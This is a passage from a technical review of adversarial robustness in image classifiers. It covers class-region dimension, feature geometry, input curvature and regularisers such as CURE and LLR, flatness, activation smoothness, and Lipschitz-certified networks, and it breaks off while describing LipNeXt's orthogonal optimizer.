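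The estimates for ordinary networks are almost exactly what noise alone would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed how a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio. When the data include every pixel, their rule becomes

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value)

By this rule, a million images of pure noise would give a dimension estimate of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. The reported figures were about 3,060 and over 130,000. So for ordinary networks, the dimension adds little to the finding about distance: a very small change to nearly any noise image makes the network confidently assign it to any chosen class. That finding still matters, and it goes further than Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that a network assigned most noise images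 to some class.

An informal test posted online started the search from images of a single uniform colour instead. The participation ratio was then about 3 and the neighbour estimate about 13. Uniform colours vary in three dimensions (red, green and blue), so the participation ratio again matched that of the starting images. A better sampler would keep moving inside the region until its position no longer depended on where it started.

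The estimates for robust networks are more informative, because the search had to change the noise a great deal. But a region with a participation ratio of 250 can still be large. Shifting the overall brightness of each noise image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.073, or about 19 of the 255 brightness steps, lowers the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 250, although the images vary as much as before in all the other directions.

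More than one direction changes in real robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues found that as robustness increased, the eigenvalues spread out and some directions shrank, though none of the networks had eigenvalues as small as those of natural images, which go below a millionth. The variance also shifted from fine detail to coarse patterns. So the fall in dimension reflects a real change in the samples, but we can't infer from it how much the region's volume shrank.

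The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Salvatore and colleagues use natural images to represent the human perceptual manifold, but people also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint static over it, so their manifold is solid too. Such static would hardly affect the participation ratio, but it could greatly increase the neighbour estimate, which depends on small distances. When strong noise was added around recognisable objects in the same informal test, both estimates were about 250. That is close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks, so part of the gap between people and networks may come from using clean photographs for people and altered noise for networks.

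### Does robustness require low dimension?

A classifier can be robust even if the dimension of its regions doesn't match that of human concepts, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. On the two concentric spheres, for example, a classifier that checks only a point's distance from the center is as robust as the data allow. Yet its region for the inner sphere is a solid ball with all 500 dimensions, and its region for the outer sphere is everything outside that ball.

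A flat boundary is another counterexample. If a region is everything on one side of a plane, the search moves each noise image straight to the plane, which removes the variance in one direction. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio is 3,071 however far away the plane is. The hypothesis could still hold for photographs, because each class covers a tiny part of the input space and a network could give low confidence to everything else.

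The results for photographs fit the overall trend less closely. The network with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the maximum. Either it gained substantial robustness with little fall in dimension for that class, or its robustness was concentrated in other classes. Robust accuracy for each class would help decide between these explanations.

Confidence may also account for part of the trend. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its probabilities more extreme without changing its decision boundaries or which attacks succeed. With ten classes, if the other nine have equal scores, a class must lead them by 4.39 to reach a probability of 0.9. After the multiplication, an original lead of 0.44 is enough. The search would stop earlier and leave more of the starting noise, so the measured dimension and the distance could both change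 even if robustness did not.

Robust networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, they typically gave correctly classified images a probability of 60 to 70 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold, while ordinary networks often gave 85 per cent or more. A search in a robust network therefore has to find images that the network classifies more confidently than it does typical photographs. Rescaling every network to the same typical confidence before sampling would remove this difference.

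The more robust networks also tend to be newer and larger, and to have trained on more synthetic images. Nobody had trained any of the 18 to lower the dimension of its regions, so the correlation doesn't show whether lower dimension causes robustness or whether adversarial training produces both. A direct test would be to penalize dimension during training and then run AutoAttack.

### An earlier measurement with the opposite result

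Two of the three researchers had measured class regions before, using slices of the input space instead of samples that start from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used the fact that two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't.

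They took a random flat slice through a training image from another class and searched it for an image that the network would assign to the target class. They repeated this with slices of different dimensions to find the smallest dimension, d*, at which the search reliably reached a target-class probability of 50 per cent. The region's effective dimension is then D − d*. A curved region also has to be large enough, as seen from the starting image, for a slice to hit it.

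For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every class, which agrees with the later work. But Fort and colleagues found that better networks had higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose as the training set grew from 250 to 50,000 images, and again when they added altered copies of the images. It was also higher in wider networks and lower in networks trained on random labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions also lost less accuracy under random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption.

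Averaging the outputs of several networks was the exception, since it both improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. An image must then satisfy several networks at once. For small groups, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

The 2026 paper does not cite this result. The two findings are compatible if ordinary improvements enlarge the regions and adversarial training shrinks them, since the earlier study measured robustness to random corruption, not attacks. The studies also use different thresholds and definitions of dimension. Applying both methods to the same networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measurements. Until then, a lower dimension is not a reliable sign of robustness in general.

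Attacks confined to a slice also suggest a simpler explanation. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) reports that the success of PGD within a set of directions V depends on the budget ε through

ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

where X is the whole input space and q is 2 for L2 attacks and 1 for L-infinity attacks. An attacker limited to a tenth of the dimensions would need about 3.2 times the L2 budget, or ten times the L-infinity budget, for the same success. A simple linear model gives the same formula. A flat boundary close to the image could therefore explain why attacks succeed in so many directions, with no need for a region of any particular overall shape.

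### Geometry inside the network

Other methods measure a network's internal features. A perceptual manifold is the set of inputs that lead to a given output. Researchers can also start with a set of related inputs, such as all the attacked versions of one photograph, and measure the cloud of features they produce.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* to compare three kinds of ImageNet network. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training at 4/255. The third, VOneNet, has first layers that imitate the primate primary visual cortex and add random noise to their output. It was more robust than the ordinary network but much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

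One study attacked each of 100 images 50 times from random starting points within a box of 8/255, and followed the resulting clouds of perturbed images through the layers. Its main measure was width, the radius of a cloud multiplied by the square root of its dimension. Width stayed roughly stable from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network, but grew in the ordinary network and VOneNet.

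VOneNet instead gets its robustness from internal noise, which spreads the features of even an unaltered image into a cloud. For small attacks, this cloud overlaps the one from the attacked versions. To measure the overlap, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart, and its error rate rose as the attacks got weaker. With more noise, the two clouds overlap even for larger attacks, but the clouds of different classes also overlap, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

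They found the same pattern in speech recognition networks. Some of the benefit remained when they trained with noise and removed it for the attack, so the benefit does not come only from noise disrupting the attacker's gradients. They evaluated robustness using PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which is a sensible adaptation but a less demanding test than using several different attacks. The results suggest that a network can become robust without keeping the clouds narrow, at least against small attacks.

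A third kind of measurement is the curvature of the path that a network's features follow during a video. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the features for three successive frames, the curvature is the angle between the steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, which is zero when the features move in a straight line. This is different from the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Perceptual experiments indicate that human vision represents natural videos along straighter paths than their pixel values follow, a property called perceptual straightness.

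Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, measured the curvature of the paths that successive video frames trace through many networks' representations, using 12 short greyscale videos. Ordinary image classifiers generally made the paths more curved than they were in pixel values, while most adversarially trained ones made them straighter. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, straighter paths correlated with higher accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

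Networks that were robust to image corruptions did not straighten the videos, nor did adversarially trained networks for segmentation, which label every pixel in an image. In a version of VOneNet, the paths became straighter up to the layer that adds noise, but after that layer they became far more curved than the input. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, not robustness itself, produces straight paths.

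Researchers have tried the kind of intervention on straightness that is missing for dimension. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, trained networks to increase the average cosine of the angle between successive steps. A network could satisfy this objective by giving every frame the same features or by moving all its features steadily in one direction, so they added terms that keep the features varied and uncorrelated. The training sequences showed MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images smoothly moving or changing size. The digits also rotated, and the CIFAR-10 images gradually changed in colour and lighting.

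These networks were more robust to noise and attacks than networks of the same design trained to give every frame of a sequence the same features. Adding the straightness objective to other label-free training methods also made them more robust. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training networks to tolerate random noise or attacks straightened their paths, so the effect seems to run in both directions. These training experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation across published networks. But straightening was compared with other label-free methods, whose robustness is low to begin with, so the results do not show that it can match or improve on adversarial training.

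## Curvature: measurements and training penalties

Researchers have directly lowered input curvature (how fast the gradient changes near an image) during training, which they have not done with the dimension of class regions. Their experiments help show whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it.

### How curvature shortens an attack

The loss near an image is roughly a quadratic function. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this approximation to work out how far an attacker has to go. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the network makes an error, the gradient has length g, and the curvature along the gradient is ν. A step of length s along the gradient raises the loss by

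gs + ½νs²

Setting this equal to c and solving for s gives the length of step that causes an error:

s = (−g + √(g² + 2νc)) / ν

When g and c are both 1, the step is 1 at zero curvature, 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. Two networks with the same loss and slope at an image can therefore differ by a factor of four in the size of the step needed to fool them.

When curvature is high, the slope at the image has little effect on the step length. At ν = 24, halving the slope g lengthens the step only from 0.25 to 0.27, while at zero curvature it would double the step. A defence that only reduces the slope at the training images may therefore do little except mask the gradient from attackers.

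In many dimensions, curvature depends on direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If ν is the largest eigenvalue, the formula gives a lower limit on the smallest harmful step. The limit is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With a cosine of 0.43, g = c = 1 and ν = 4, the smallest harmful step is between 0.5 and 0.61.

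Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the network on adversarial examples for 20 more epochs (passes through the data), and the alignment rose to 0.90. Before this training, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. The training made the large ones much smaller. Many networks are exactly linear within small cells, so the second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore compared gradients at points a short distance apart, which measures how the slope changes from cell to cell.

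The drop in curvature also left the loss nearly linear, so taking more steps made an attack only slightly stronger. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0 per cent under the one-step attack and 0.2 per cent under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, these figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent.

### Penalties on curvature

Low curvature might be only a side effect of adversarial training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), has four steps:

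1. Compute the gradient of the loss at a training image x.
2. Move a short distance h in the direction z given by the signs of that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Add the squared length of the difference between the two gradients to the training loss, multiplied by a constant.

The penalty is ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², which is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. Measuring curvature fully would require checking many directions, but only a few are strongly curved and the gradient tends to point towards them. CURE therefore checks one direction, z, which takes two gradient computations, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

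Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from linearity over the whole box of allowed changes. For a change δ, the gradient at x predicts a loss of L(x) + δ·∇L(x). Their measure of nonlinearity, γ, is the largest error in this prediction anywhere in the box:

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

No allowed change δ to the input can raise the loss by more than the rise the gradient predicts plus γ, the largest error in that prediction over all allowed changes. Local linearity regularization (LLR) searches for the δ with the largest error, then penalises both the error and the predicted change in loss at that δ.

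The search resembles the attack in adversarial training but needs fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues used only one or two attack steps in adversarial training, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. The networks had learned a loss so curved that short attacks failed during training, but longer ones still succeeded. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46 per cent. A network trained with LLR had 44.5 per cent accuracy with only two steps.

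### Comparison with adversarial training

In the original CURE experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 36.3 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. For a larger WideResNet, the figures were 41.4 and 45.8 per cent. CURE was thus about four to seven points behind, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the results comparable. Its robustness did not seem to come from masked gradients, because 100 attack steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1 per cent and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD.

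Qin and colleagues retrained all the methods with the same WideResNet design and a smooth activation function, and tested them with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. One of the methods, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack, at 8/255 |
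| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

These tests predate AutoAttack, but the scores would probably be similar under it. Qin and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' published network to 44.54 per cent, and AutoAttack gives 44.04 per cent for a network from the same line of work. By that comparison, LLR would score about 52 per cent under AutoAttack, a few points above plain adversarial training, and CURE would score a few points below plain adversarial training. LLR's lead over the best rival was smaller than it appears in the table, because a published TRADES network of a different size reached 52.58 per cent under the same attack.

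On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0 per cent accuracy and adversarial training 39.7 per cent. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 of Google's TPU processors, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. The accuracy figures are less certain than those for CIFAR-10, because Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 test images and lacked the compute to try all 1,000 classes as targets. At 16/255, every method scored below 8 per cent.

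Adversarial training with more data and larger networks has since overtaken both penalties. The RobustBench record of 73.71 per cent is about 21 points above LLR's result, which would be about average among the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compiled.

The record network trained on 300 million synthetic images and had far more compute, so that gap does not show that linearity penalties are useless. With equal data, LLR was three points better than adversarial training. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, gaining three points near the frontier takes about ten times as many training images. LLR is therefore worth testing with modern synthetic data, though its advantage may come from reducing overfitting, which a huge training set also does.

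### Low curvature without a low slope

The experiments with CURE do not separate curvature from slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues came closer in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) by building a low-curvature network that could still have a steep loss. They measured normalised curvature, the largest curvature at a point divided by the length of the gradient there.

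They proved that a limit on each layer's curvature and slope limits the normalised curvature of the whole network. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so the bending comes from the activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that a network applies to the output of each unit. Srinivas and colleagues used one called centred softplus:

(1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2)

When β is large, this activation function is close to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. As β approaches zero, it becomes the straight line x/2. Training adjusts β separately in each layer and penalises large values of β. The researchers also fixed the largest slope of most linear layers at 1 and penalised the slope of the layers that rescale the features.

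They compared this network with others on CIFAR-100, including one trained with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The attacks were PGD with an L2 limit of 0.2:

| Training method | Average gradient length | Average normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
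| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalised curvature to about a quarter of its original value raised accuracy under attack by less than two points. The gradient penalty, which more than halved the slope, raised it by 22 points. Low curvature helped more when the slope was already small, adding almost five points to the gradient penalty's result. The adversarially trained network had more than twice the normalised curvature of the network that combined low curvature with the gradient penalty, but it was more robust.

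CURE penalizes changes in the gradient, but in the table, the network trained with it had the same gradient length as the one trained with the gradient penalty, and nearly the same robustness. CURE may therefore work largely by reducing the gradient's length, which would weaken Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works.

A two-class example shows why a curvature penalty also reduces the slope of the loss. Suppose the correct class has probability p, and its logit lead over the other class changes linearly with slope w as the input moves. The usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, then has a slope of size w(1 − p) and curvature w²p(1 − p), so reducing w reduces both. Qin and colleagues proved a more general version, in which γ limits the slope term for any network whose loss is roughly quadratic nearby. They found that penalising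 γ alone could be enough, although adding the slope term worked better on ImageNet.

The step-size formula does not predict the results in the table well. With c = 1 and the networks' average slopes and curvatures, it gives a step of 0.015 for the ordinary network, 0.027 for the low-curvature one, 0.049 for the adversarially trained one and 0.067 for the combined one. It puts the last two in the wrong order and predicts a much larger benefit from low curvature alone than the attacks showed. Averages over images may be misleading if a few have very steep losses, and a quadratic fitted at the image may be inaccurate once an attacker has moved 0.2.

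Srinivas and colleagues say the combined method performs on a par with adversarial training and is about 1.4 times faster. These claims hold only for small changes to the input and a light version of adversarial training, with three attack steps and an L2 limit of 0.1. Tests usually use a limit of 0.5, and the combined network was already falling further behind the adversarially trained one as the attacks grew from 0.05 to 0.2.

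### A curved loss can have a flat boundary

The curvature of the loss can differ greatly from the curvature of the decision boundary. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but with two classes its loss has a curvature of w²p(1 − p), which peaks at w²/4 on the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes that peak a hundred times higher without moving the boundary. Dividing the scores by a large number makes the loss almost linear, however curved the boundary is.

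Normalised curvature still has this problem. For the linear classifier it is wp, which grows with the scores. Comparing the loss curvature of two networks therefore partly compares how confident they are.

The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. The ideal boundary between the two concentric spheres has a radius of 1.15, so its curvature is 0.87 in every direction. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in a few, and that networks were most vulnerable along the curved ones.

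The curvature of a decision boundary affects robustness to random noise more than robustness to an attacker who knows the shortest way to the boundary. Suppose the nearest point of a boundary is 0.1 from an image with 3,072 dimensions. The attacker needs a step of 0.1 whether the boundary is flat or curved. A random step typically has to be about 5.5 long to cross a flat boundary, because only a small part of the step is directed towards it. That length falls to about 4 if the boundary bends towards the image with a curvature of 1 in ten directions, and to about 0.43 if it bends that much in every direction. A boundary that is flat in most directions is therefore consistent with a network that tolerates random noise but fails under attack.

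Adversarial training seems to change both kinds of curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew cross-sections through CIFAR-10 images and found that the boundary was flatter and farther away after adversarial fine-tuning. It is the greater distance that protects against the shortest attack.

### Smoother activation functions

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and rounding it off makes a network smoother and takes little extra compute. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on attacked test images falls.

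Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) argue in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that more smoothness is not always better. They used three families of activation functions with an adjustable parameter α. The maximum second derivative is α/4 for the family based on softplus, a rounded version of ReLU; α/2 for the family based on Swish, a similar function that dips slightly below zero; and α for the third.

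For each family, Yu and colleagues trained networks with α from 1 to 50 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The curves for the three families differed when plotted against α but nearly coincided when plotted against the maximum second derivative, as long as that maximum was below 15. Robustness peaked when the maximum was between 4 and 10. The same range was best for two network sizes, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each setting only once, but so many settings agreed that chance is an unlikely explanation.

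The standard form of Swish has a maximum second derivative of only 0.5, and the maximum for the best activation functions was 8 to 20 times higher. Rounding off ReLU's corner can help, but the usual smooth functions seem to round it too much for this kind of training.

Yu and colleagues suggest that activation functions with a maximum second derivative below 4 limit what a network can express. That can't be the full explanation, because a network can compensate by rescaling its weights. If we multiply the weights coming into a unit by 16 and divide those going out by 16, standard Swish behaves exactly like a version with a maximum of 8, so both versions can express the same functions. The best range must therefore depend on how training proceeds from the usual starting weights, and it might shift with different starting weights or a different penalty on weight size.

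For functions above the best range, their explanation is based on the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which were smallest in the range from 4 to 10 and larger on either side. This is evidence about the flatness of the loss in the weights, not its curvature in the input, and the measure would also change under the rescaling just described.

### Flatness and robust overfitting

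The best evidence that flatness accompanies robustness comes from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, which compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The study changed each network's weights at random, by up to half the size of each layer's weights, and attacked the images afresh after every change. It measured flatness by the average rise in the loss on attacked test images, with a smaller rise meaning a flatter minimum. This rise had a 0.85 correlation with the loss on attacked test images before the weights were changed. The correlation was 0.54 when the study searched for the most harmful change to the weights.

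The loss under attack depends on how confident a network is in its errors, as well as on its accuracy. Larger scores raise the loss on a wrong answer and make that loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. Confidence can therefore contribute to the correlation of 0.85 without affecting accuracy. For example, training with softened labels, which discourages confidence, almost halved the average rise, from 1.21 to 0.65, but reduced the error under AutoAttack only from 62.8 to 61.2 per cent. Across the 19 training methods listed in the study, the correlation between the average rise and the error under AutoAttack works out at about 0.66.

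Much of the remaining relationship between flatness and robustness comes from robust overfitting. As networks overfitted, their minima became sharper and their test robustness fell. Stopping plain adversarial training at its best point reduced its error from 62.8 to 54.6 per cent. With the same kind of early stopping, the most robust group of methods averaged 53.6 per cent, so most of their original advantage over plain adversarial training disappeared. Flatness is a useful sign of whether adversarial training has overfitted, but this does not show that it measures how far an image is from the nearest error.

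### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues found that flatness can be high where a network has already failed. Their measure, relative sharpness, is low when the loss is flat with respect to the weights of the final layer. For one image it equals

‖w‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

where w stands for the final layer's weights, φ for the features that enter it, and pⱼ for the probability of class j. The correct label does not appear in the formula. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the middle term is 0.5. If one class has a probability of 0.999 and another has the rest, the term is about 0.002, whether or not the likelier class is correct.

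Walter and colleagues measured sharpness over ten steps of PGD at 8/255. It rose as the image approached the decision boundary, peaked there and then fell almost to zero, while the loss continued to rise. They use the term "uncanny valley" for the flat region where an attack ends up and the network is confidently wrong. They found the same pattern in four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

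Relative sharpness measures how the loss bends and ignores how steep it is, so a loss that is "flat" by this measure can still be high and steep. When a wrong class leads the correct one by a large score m, and the other classes are far behind, the loss is almost equal to m and rises nearly linearly as m grows. Its second derivative is therefore close to zero.

In another experiment, they multiplied the final layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss at most images became flatter and rose less under a weak attack. On one example image, the loss under a factor of 50 stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply. But rescaling did not move any decision boundary, so the flatter loss did not make the networks more resistant to misclassification.

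The correlation of 0.85 is compatible with the uncanny valley because the two studies made different comparisons and measured sharpness differently. The 2021 study compared whole networks, using the loss on attacked images after large changes to the weights. Networks that had memorised their training attacks were sharp by this measure and did badly on new images. Walter and colleagues compared different points in the same network, using second derivatives, which vanish wherever the network is confident. An adversarially trained network can therefore be flatter on average and more robust than another, even though the images that still fool it lie in flat regions. Low sharpness at a single input is not a reliable sign that the network's answer is right.

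### Following an attack step by step

Input curvature also affects the path of an attack. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient points in almost the same direction at every step of PGD. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether measurements of this path can be used to judge a network's robustness. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), using either ordinary training or adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 0.1 or 0.2. For each network, he then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images.

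The two kinds of adversarially trained network differed substantially in robust accuracy, but the average rise in their loss was similar, as was the angle between gradients at successive steps. The number of steps before the first error separated them better, but that measure is close to robust accuracy itself because it records how soon the attack succeeds. The experiment is small, but its results are consistent with those on CIFAR-100, where the network with the lowest curvature was not the most robust. Low curvature can help distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but curvature is a poor way to rank networks that already have low curvature.

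### From measured curvature to a guarantee

Curvature measured at an image cannot rule out an attack, because the loss may bend more sharply a short distance away. The step-size formula becomes a guarantee if ν is an upper limit on curvature everywhere, c is the lead of the top class over a rival, and g is the slope of that lead at the image. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes how to calculate such limits layer by layer. If no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1, the limit for the network is the sum of the limits for its layers. The paper uses these limits to certify a safe distance around each image and as a penalty during training.

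A limit on curvature can certify a larger distance than a limit on slope. Suppose the top class leads by 1, and the lead has a slope of 1 at the image but could have a slope as high as 3 elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant alone guarantees a safe distance of 1/3. If the curvature is at most 0.5 everywhere, the formula guarantees 0.83, because the slope cannot rise quickly enough to reach 3 near the image. The advantage disappears when the curvature limit is loose, and at a limit of 24 the formula guarantees only 0.25.

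## Bounding how fast the output can change: Lipschitz networks and certificates

Limiting curvature is one way to guarantee a safe distance around an image, but most researchers who want such a guarantee limit the slope instead. They design networks that have a known Lipschitz constant whatever weights they learn.

Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance, or radius, of an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certificate at a chosen radius, so it is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

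*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a review of the field's first ten years, points out that a network can be robust without being certifiable, and vice versa. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its certificates are tiny if its margins are small. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, because if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate proves only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby images.

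Deciding exactly whether an ordinary ReLU network is robust at an image is NP-complete, and exact checks are too slow for large networks. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, computing a robustness certificate takes only one run of it.

### From a margin to a safe distance

A network's scores for all the classes form a vector. If this vector has Lipschitz constant L, changing the image by a distance r moves the vector by at most Lr. To change the prediction, an attacker has to erase the top class's lead over some rival. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the rival's by the same amount, t. The lead then shrinks by 2t while the vector moves only √2 t. The lead can therefore shrink by at most √2 Lr, and the prediction cannot change as long as

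r < margin / (√2 L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the same formula by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the margin. With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a safe distance of 0.354. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 test radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, requires a margin of 0.2.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but this gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

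### Building a network with a constant of 1

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

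The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

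Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so they preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. A stack of them has a true Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants.

The activation functions between layers also matter. ReLU never increases distances, but it flattens all negative values to zero, and a network whose layers cannot stretch anything cannot recover the lost slope. For example, the absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Splitting x into x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and so does adding the two results. Scaling both steps down to a constant of 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves the possible margin. Designers therefore prefer activations that preserve lengths. A common choice is MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and puts the larger one first.

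Brau and colleagues sort the methods for keeping weights orthogonal into three groups. The first penalizes the difference between WᵀW and I, which makes the weights nearly orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is only approximately 1. Most designs instead train an unrestricted matrix and convert it, each time the network runs, into one that is orthogonal or never stretches a vector. This enforces the constraint exactly but adds computation to every training step, especially for convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, because many of the conversions require Fourier transforms. The third group uses an optimizer that moves only between orthogonal matrices.

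A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes certificates valid but doesn't make them large, so training also has to produce wide margins. Most methods do this by changing the loss, typically by subtracting √2 times the target radius from the correct class's score during training. This pushes the network to score the correct class above the others by at least that much. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a single design to either 93.2 per cent clean accuracy or 61.7 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by changing only the loss.

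### Why attention resists a bound

In a transformer, attention gives each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products between tokens. If the tokens have size R, a small change to one of them shifts these products in proportion to R. This changes the weights, which multiply values that also have size R, so the output can change by about R² times as much as the input. Because R has no upper limit, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

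Pixel values have limits, so a bound exists for images. Luo and colleagues review several such bounds, which grow with the square of the input's size and with the number of tokens. A modified form of attention that uses squared distances between tokens instead of products has a bound that doesn't depend on the input's size. That bound still grows roughly as √n log n for n tokens, so it is about 20 times higher for 10,000 tokens than for 100. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

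### LipNeXt: staying orthogonal during training

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced a design that uses neither attention nor convolution, with trained versions of up to two billion weights. Its optimizer works on the manifold of orthogonal matrices, which is a set of possible weights and is unrelated to the data manifold.

A two-dimensional example shows why ordinary training steps fail. Suppose the weight matrix is the identity and the gradient calls for a rotation by 0.1 radians. Adding that change to the entries of the matrix gives a new one that also stretches every vector by 0.5 per cent. After a thousand such steps, vectors would be about 145 times too long. LipNeXt multiplies by a rotation instead:

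1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix X.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that points off the manifold.
3. Convert the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap places.
4. Replace X with X exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

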